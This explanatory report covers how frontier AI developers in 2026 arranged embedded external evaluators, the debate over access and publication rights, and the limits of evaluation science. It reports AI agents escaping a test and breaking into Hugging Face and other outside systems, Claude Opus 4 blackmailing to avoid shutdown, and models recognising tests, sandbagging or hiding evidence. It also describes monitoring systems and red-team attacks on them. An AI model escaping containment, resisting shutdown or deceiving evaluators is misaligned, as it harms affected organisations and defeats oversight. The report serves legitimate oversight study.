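# Publishing external-evaluator arrangements and early-warning commitments at frontier AI developers

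## What is being asked of frontier AI developers, and why now?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the usual list includes Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and mostly decide for themselves how to respond to the results.

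Frontier AI developers are being asked to let outsiders check their safety work, from inside the company if necessary, and to promise to tell each other and governments about signs of danger. Several developers have agreed to some version of both, but much of the detail is still undecided, including who gets in, what they see, what they may publish, and what a company must report, to whom and how fast.

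### Who the outsiders are

An external evaluator, which some companies call an "assessor", is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the head of a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI companies estimates that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

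METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much models can do on their own and recently began investigating accidents. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and why. SecureBio tests what models know about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

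Governments have evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute has run joint tests with its American counterpart, a part of the US Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

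These bodies do three different jobs. Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks and studying its responses, to find out what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. The results can inform the decision whether to release it. Auditing a company's practices means checking that the company does what it says, for instance that the monitoring it describes is switched on and that someone reads the alerts. Investigating an incident means finding out why something went wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, describes METR's approach to incidents as involving reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

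An external evaluator can test a model from its own office, given an account and some time. An audit or investigation requires internal records and people willing to answer questions. Embedded evaluators are meant to meet this need. They are external evaluators who work inside the developer for weeks or longer, with access to internal systems and staff.

### Terms, findings and warnings

"Transparency" in this debate can refer to any of three things that a company might publish, and it helps to keep them apart.

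Developers are being asked to publish the terms of their arrangements with external evaluators, which cover scope, access, timing, payment, confidentiality, redaction and publication. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, narrowed the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. A reader who knows how little time SecureBio had will give less weight to its conclusions about Astra. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting based on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists six kinds of context that help readers judge an evaluation: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the method, the resources the auditor could access, the integrity of the process, and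 how the result was reviewed.

The request also covers the evaluator's findings. In November 2026, for example, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the company's heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check. Readers also need context to interpret the findings. OpenAI itself holds that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the set-up was meant to test, as well as the result.

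An early-warning commitment is a developer's promise, made in advance, to pass specified risk signals to specified recipients within a set time. A risk signal is information suggesting that a danger has appeared or grown, such as a new capability, a failed safeguard or an incident. The trigger is the observable condition that obliges the developer to send the warning. A developer can make this commitment without having an outside evaluator.

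The case for secrecy is strongest for findings, which can contain trade secrets or instructions useful to an attacker. It is harder to see what an attacker would learn from the number of days an evaluator had, or from a company's commitment to notify a government agency within a set number of hours.

### How the demand arose

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House, among them testing by outside experts before release and sharing information about risks. That September, developers also began to publish safety frameworks. In these policies, a company names the capability levels at which a model would become seriously dangerous and says what it will do when a model gets near them.

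The practice spread quickly, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published one by December 2025. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting the development of a model. All twelve included something on accountability, but METR describes this element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. Outsiders would mostly have to take a company's word for whether it had kept to its framework. The EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers bring in third-party evaluators, and as of late September 2026 NPR knew of no law anywhere that required it.

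*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argues that society may need the option to buy time, and that each company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

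On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and on 30 July announced three cases in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations (both dates are from SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*). In August OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the level its framework calls "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level.

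Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* that two Anthropic employees, Jon Benton and Jacob Coxon, then resigned within a couple of weeks of each other. Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Coxon, who had worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", and several of his colleagues publicly supported him.

The incidents took place during internal testing, so an outside evaluation of the finished product at release would have come too late to prevent them. The public learned of the break-ins when the companies chose to disclose them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which rogue agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

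### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought that in six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the incident but were more capable could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

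He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that third-party evaluators would confirm they had done so. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and staff close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team. The evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once and on its own, and called on governments to require it of the others.
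2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for companies that compete with each other, so it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. Amodei would begin with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

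Amodei calls the first step the key one for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Suppose a company announces that it will delay its next training run until its safeguards catch up. Its rivals see only what it releases, often months after training, so it could keep training and use the new model internally without outsiders knowing. A rival that suspects this has a strong commercial reason to press ahead, which leaves the first company little reason to hold back. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

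Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties, which an evaluator invited in by Anthropic would lack. He is right about the difference. But Amodei's purpose is to let rivals and governments know whether a company is keeping its word, and an evaluator can mostly achieve that without the power to punish, but only if it is free to tell others what it saw.

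The essay promised that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic deciding what a report concludes or whether it comes out. Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, put this to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies. Chiodo thought that a first proposal that reserves the right to hold things back has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, since hardly any company would open its systems without some protection for its secrets. But "proprietary" is a broad word, and how much Anthropic could withhold depends heavily on who decides what it covers.

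### What the rivals said

The heads of the main competing companies answered within days, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected their replies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that frontier development needed pacing. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start.

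Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had made a different proposal, that competitors give each other early access to new models and look for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed to be worked out. He connected the essay to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

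Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on the direction, but only Altman took up the first step as Amodei had framed it. Musk would have rivals do the checking, while Hassabis would have a central body do it. Musk's scheme would also send risk signals directly to competitors, which makes it loosely similar to an early-warning commitment.

Others doubted the motive. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, said that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, without first asking for their preferred regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the group "a cartel by any other name". Both complaints apply mainly to the second step, in which the companies want government help to coordinate. Neither is a strong argument against letting evaluators in, which Anthropic had committed to doing without waiting for anyone else.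 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected to safety work being done in private and asked for his company to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

By the end of September, six companies had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Debate then turned to the detailed terms of such work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people with knowledge of the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,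 welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

Nobody can settle disputes like these from a chief executive's essay or a post on X. The agreement between developer and evaluator defines what "employee-like access" and "without editorial control" mean, and a promise to warn others means little until it specifies what triggers a warning, who receives it and by when. The questions are therefore whether developers should publish their evaluator arrangements and early-warning commitments, and what the published text would have to specify before outsiders could rely on it.

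## What does an external evaluator do?

An external evaluator gathers evidence for and against a claim about a model or a company, and reports how well the evidence supports it. One such claim is that a new model gives novices no serious help with making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives a very similar example in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). This claim is harder to establish than it sounds.

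### From claim to published report

The evaluator and the developer first have to agree on what the claim means. A "novice" could be someone with no scientific training or a biology student. "Serious help" needs a comparison, usually with what the same person could manage using a search engine. "The model" could be the product customers will use, with its filters on, or the underlying model without them. Some claims are already fairly specific. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's work at OpenAI covers four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

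Next the developer provides access, which may mean an account, a special version of the model, documents or a desk in the developer's office. The Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. That is reasonable, since a model without its safeguards would be useful to people who want to misuse it.

The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a stage called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester phrased the request badly or allowed too little computing time. So evaluators rewrite their instructions, allow repeated attempts and connect the model to tools such as search engines. The Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. An attacker with months to try may find wording that works, so an evaluator who stops early is likely to report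 the model as safer than it is.

Evaluators can run tests themselves in several ways. The cheapest is a fixed set of questions, which the evaluator can score automatically. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand for dangerous behaviour or abilities. An uplift study measures how much the model improves people's performance. One group of novices attempts harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help, and a comparison group attempts the same tasks with only the internet. Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence about the biological claim, but they take the longest.

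Evaluation results can be hard to interpret. Transformer's January 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies had relied on low scores to justify releasing models, reasoning that a model that could not pass a biology quiz could hardly help to build a weapon. But scores rose, and in September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts managed with internet access. A developer whose model scores this high needs some other argument for safety, although the score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes much more than correcting instructions.

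The Forum wants reviewers to ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a grasp of general microbiology, and to check that the questions cover the abilities experts consider necessary for making one. A common mistake is to assume that something doesn't exist because no evidence of it was found, for example by concluding that nobody can get round a safeguard because a few testers failed to.

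Finally, the evaluator writes up the work and the developer reviews the draft, at least for factual errors and confidential or hazardous details. How much the developer may change depends on their agreement. In a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but when a developer holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it chose not to block.

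### What each level of access adds

Evaluators have no single agreed scale for describing their access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. For example, an evaluator without that access would be less able to check the biological-weapon claim.

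With the most basic access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers, as a customer would. The evaluator asks for help with the difficult steps, first directly and then by indirect routes that an attacker might try. If the model gives a novice serious help, the claim is false, and the evaluator needs no further access to show it. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns only that the safeguards held against these testers on these attempts. The model might know nothing useful, or it might have been trained to refuse questions it could answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such training often changes a model only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities within reach.

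Testing a version without safeguards helps to tell these possibilities apart. The developer supplies a model with little or no safety training and turns off the filters around it. If novices using this version do no better in an uplift study than novices with a search engine, the result supports the claim without relying on the safeguards, and the claim should hold even if someone bypasses them or steals the model. If the novices do better, the claim is true only while the safeguards work, so the evaluator has to test those separately.

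Evaluators can better understand why a model scored as it did if they can see its written reasoning and test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide these from customers. Suppose the version without safeguards does badly on the laboratory questions. Its written reasoning might show that it misread the format, or that it recognised a test and gave a poor answer on purpose. If an earlier checkpoint did well on the same questions, later training may have taught the model to withhold correct answers. An evaluator who has ruled out these explanations can say with more confidence that the model lacks the ability. Written reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate failure is still weak evidence, because models do not write down everything that affects their answers.

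Internal documents, logs and staff provide evidence about the company as well as the model. They can reveal whether the developer released the version that the evaluator tested, and whether an internal study reached the opposite conclusion. Usage logs could show whether anyone has already obtained dangerous help. The Forum concedes that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work but give little evidence of how they perform under stress. That is a good reason to ask for the logs and speak to the people who run the system. The logs also need protecting, since AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, as METR warned in October 2026.

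An evaluator can also have deep access of one kind and none of another. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer in that position can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but must largely trust the evidence itself. For the biological claim, someone who read the full internal file but never used the model could miss a failure that a customer would find within a few hours of use.

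Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that deep access is meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Besides access, Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic takes sufficient access to mean access to its models as well as information about how it trained them and how its safeguards work.

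### When developers want outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's report gives the developers' own view, which is that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, and that developers decide when to bring assessors in and how thorough the assessment should be. The Forum thinks outside assessors are most valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous level of capability, or when the developer is introducing a new kind of safeguard. They can also help in highly specialised or classified fields where the company lacks data or expertise.

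The Forum describes three functions for this work. The first is confirmation, in which assessors check what the developer has already done by rerunning its tests, examining its methods or following its argument from evidence to conclusion. For the biological claim, they might repeat the tests on which the model came closest to the danger threshold. The second is robustness, in which assessors use methods of their own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards. If they reach the same conclusion with different methods, the claim is much stronger. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills the company lacks, for example by designing a biology test for its internal use. This is useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to an independent check.

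The Forum also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It reasons, sensibly, that few organisations can do this work securely and that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

However, somebody has to know in advance which information is necessary. That is feasible for the biological claim, where everyone broadly agrees on what would count as evidence, but much less feasible when the evaluator is looking for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because the developer may have seen no reason to share the decisive record. The report also leaves out broader auditing practices and checks of regulatory compliance, so it barely addresses whether a company keeps its safety promises, which is what Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check.

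### METR's proposal for assessing alignment

METR's alignment assessment proposal of October 2026 is the most demanding design so far. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says it sets out a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI says it envisions "a broad survey of misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. METR says that outside researchers running their own experiments would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

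An evaluator of the biological claim would rarely need so much access, because that claim is about ability, and an expert can usually tell whether a laboratory procedure would work. A claim about alignment covers what a model would do across a huge range of situations, including ones in which it might have a reason to hide its behaviour. Testing the finished model shows only how it behaved in the situations the tester chose. An evaluator with the training code could also change part of the training, rerun it on a smaller scale and see whether the bad behaviour appears or goes away. The result would be evidence about what causes the behaviour, and so about whether the next model is likely to share it.

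METR also thinks evaluators should look at whole companies. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misalignment, repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. For example, an assessment at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in.

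OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment it and METR agreed on in November is narrower than the proposal. It focuses on one large training run, so METR could find failures in that run but could conclude little about the worst behaviour anywhere in the company. Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

For the proposal to work, evaluators would need enough skilled people and time, or much better tools for reading the records, as well as access. When METR and Redwood Research staff investigated that break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. An evaluator with employee-like access to a whole company would face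 far more material.

### The limits of the science

Tests are often poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may act differently if it has memory, tools, a role to play or reason to believe that someone is testing it. No tester can try every combination. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation, and she called the result "a mess".

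Some tests are also badly designed. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and leading to exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a well-known example in which Anthropic researchers let models read the emails of a fictional man who planned to switch the AI off and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a deliberately shocking demonstration of what the risks look like. That defence is fair, since one case is enough to prove that a model can do something, but the experiment is almost no evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use,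 which a company needs to know before release.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining three sources of evidence to make up for the weaknesses of each. Fixed tests check for failures the company already knows about, so they can detect when one returns but seldom find new ones. Records from training and real use cover a much wider range of situations. The company also uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave. An outside evaluator who has only an account with the developer can build fixed tests and run a search, but depends on the developer for the records.

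Models are also getting better at recognising tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or perform below its ability, and either would mislead the evaluator. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's conduct or just taught it to do well on the tests.

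OpenAI's evidence is less bleak than Selsam's warning. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in practice. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how often it will misbehave at least as much as how it ranks. OpenAI adds that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep rebuilding their tests.

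Tests also become less useful as models become more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is incapable, and has to show that safeguards and monitoring would stop the harm. An outsider can test some of these protections through an ordinary account, but not the monitoring that a company applies to its internal agents. METR has sent staff to spend three weeks attacking such monitoring systems, at Anthropic in a project published in March 2026 and at OpenAI in one published that October.

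Evaluation is still useful despite these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing a very long-term goal when they game a task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

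Lack of time makes all of these problems worse. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. He expects this to get worse. SecureBio had even less time with Astra, only four business days. In four days, an evaluator can run question sets and have some experts probe the model, but cannot recruit novices, give them laboratory tasks and compare them with a control group. Such a study would provide the best evidence about the biological claim, and it is the first thing a short deadline rules out. Elicitation also suffers, and since a rushed evaluator is more likely to miss an ability than to imagine one, short deadlines tend to make models look safer than they are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give independent evaluators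 adequate time, access and information, according to AVERI. For the biological claim, adequate time would mean starting an uplift study weeks or months before the planned release, probably on an earlier checkpoint, and then checking whether the finished model is more capable.

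## What have developers agreed with their evaluators?

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, nearly as much access as its own risk staff have, and the right to publish without the company's approval. OpenAI has agreed to narrower projects with four evaluators, and chooses which employees some of those evaluators may speak to. Both companies started with terms that gave them more control.

### What evaluators used to accept

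Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers and how good it was at hacking. The testers could use their own methods, but they were studying the model, not the company.

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025 drew on existing internal material, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this non-public evidence, which helps the reader. However, it could only ask about things it already had some reason to ask about.

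OpenAI tried an arrangement closer to embedding from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers would take the summary as complete and could not allow for what was missing.

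Many of these restrictions come from ordinary commercial practice. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express described an existing contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Similar clauses appear in most technology companies' contracts and do little harm to a software supplier. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, so requiring consent can in effect give the developer a right of approval over the whole report.

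### OpenAI's seven principles

On 22 September, ten days after Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan, OpenAI published a document on what it wants outside assessors to do. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote it. The document lists four subjects for review and seven principles for conducting assessments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

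The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, and says it should specify the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must include any remaining uncertainty and risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether its staff followed the conditions the case depends on. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, a security-testing term for partial knowledge of how a system works inside.

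Under the principles, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors control their findings. Developers may ask for redactions to protect sensitive information, and they get time to fix problems before assessors publish.

In computer security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker first, so that the maker has time to fix it before attackers learn of it. The same reasoning applies to a way around a model's safeguards. It applies much less to a finding that the company skipped a promised test, since nobody can exploit that finding and delaying publication would mainly spare the company embarrassment. A developer could make the delay fairer by limiting it to findings an attacker could use.

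The principles also don't specify who decides what happens to a sensitive finding when assessors control their findings but developers can protect sensitive information.

### The October talks

Evaluators and developers spent early October arguing about the terms of their agreements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or take them to a rival. Weeks earlier, both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence, with Anthropic renouncing "editorial control" and OpenAI promising "editorial independence". A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the developers, said that some of the information needed to judge a model's risk can be information the company considers crucial intellectual property.

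One of Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion to prevent leaks. Developers' employees would watch embedded teams, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. A cooling-off period would strengthen the second measure by keeping evaluators away from rival developers for some time after an engagement ends.

Both measures have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is present. How restrictive the ban on simultaneous work is depends on whether it covers individuals or organisations. If it covered only individuals, METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as they did not share what they learned. But if the ban covered METR as a whole, one of the two companies would have to find another evaluator, in a field with only a few dozen organisations.

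Evaluators already have some protections for confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with or what its unreleased model can do, and they refer to the work by codename. Rules like these don't remove the risk of a leak, but a developer can ask for such internal barriers before it asks for exclusivity.

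Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. The two accounts therefore conflict less than Anthropic's denial suggests, because Anthropic itself says it was seeking approval rights over some evaluators' reports.

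OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The July and August exercise didn't follow that practice, since METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions, but they said they expected greater transparency in future.

The talks moved quickly. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. On 14 October, METR published its own conditions, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

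### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions to their work, but they may challenge these in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

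SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

This makes the first tier a kind of probation. A company has some reason to be careful with an evaluator it doesn't know, particularly in biology, where an inexperienced reviewer might publish something dangerous without realising it. But an evaluator on probation has an incentive to please Anthropic, which decides when the probation ends. A published test for promotion, such as two reviews completed without a leak, would weaken that incentive.

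In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include testing and attacking models and assessing whether they behave as intended, but the two companies were still working out what it could see and how it would report. By mid-October Anthropic was describing all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face, whose chief executive had asked to join.

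METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the laptops, because an evaluator often doesn't know which document to ask for until someone mentions it.

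Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News gives the same three categories as examples of what Anthropic may redact, which makes sense if METR's staff could come across such material by accident. If the list is complete, Anthropic may redact much less than Amodei's essay would allow, since he reserved the right to redact anything "proprietary". Not seeing the architecture (the design of the model's network) should seldom stop METR from checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises. An exception would be a new design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitoring often relies on the written reasoning.

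Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on a redaction, but METR can object publicly without revealing the withheld information. For example, if Anthropic removed a paragraph about a monitoring failure, saying it describes the architecture, METR could tell readers that a paragraph is missing, what kind of information it contained, and that the removal was unjustified. The paragraph would stay out, and readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. Still, a company that cares about its reputation would probably not want many such disputes.

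Some security specialists thought the team was too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people with an employee's access will also receive as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners. Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they can still be useful provided they choose what to read and the company can't predict their choices. If they say nothing about some part of Anthropic, however, that would be poor evidence that all is well there.

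METR also worked at Anthropic under different terms during the same autumn. For its report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that this work is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

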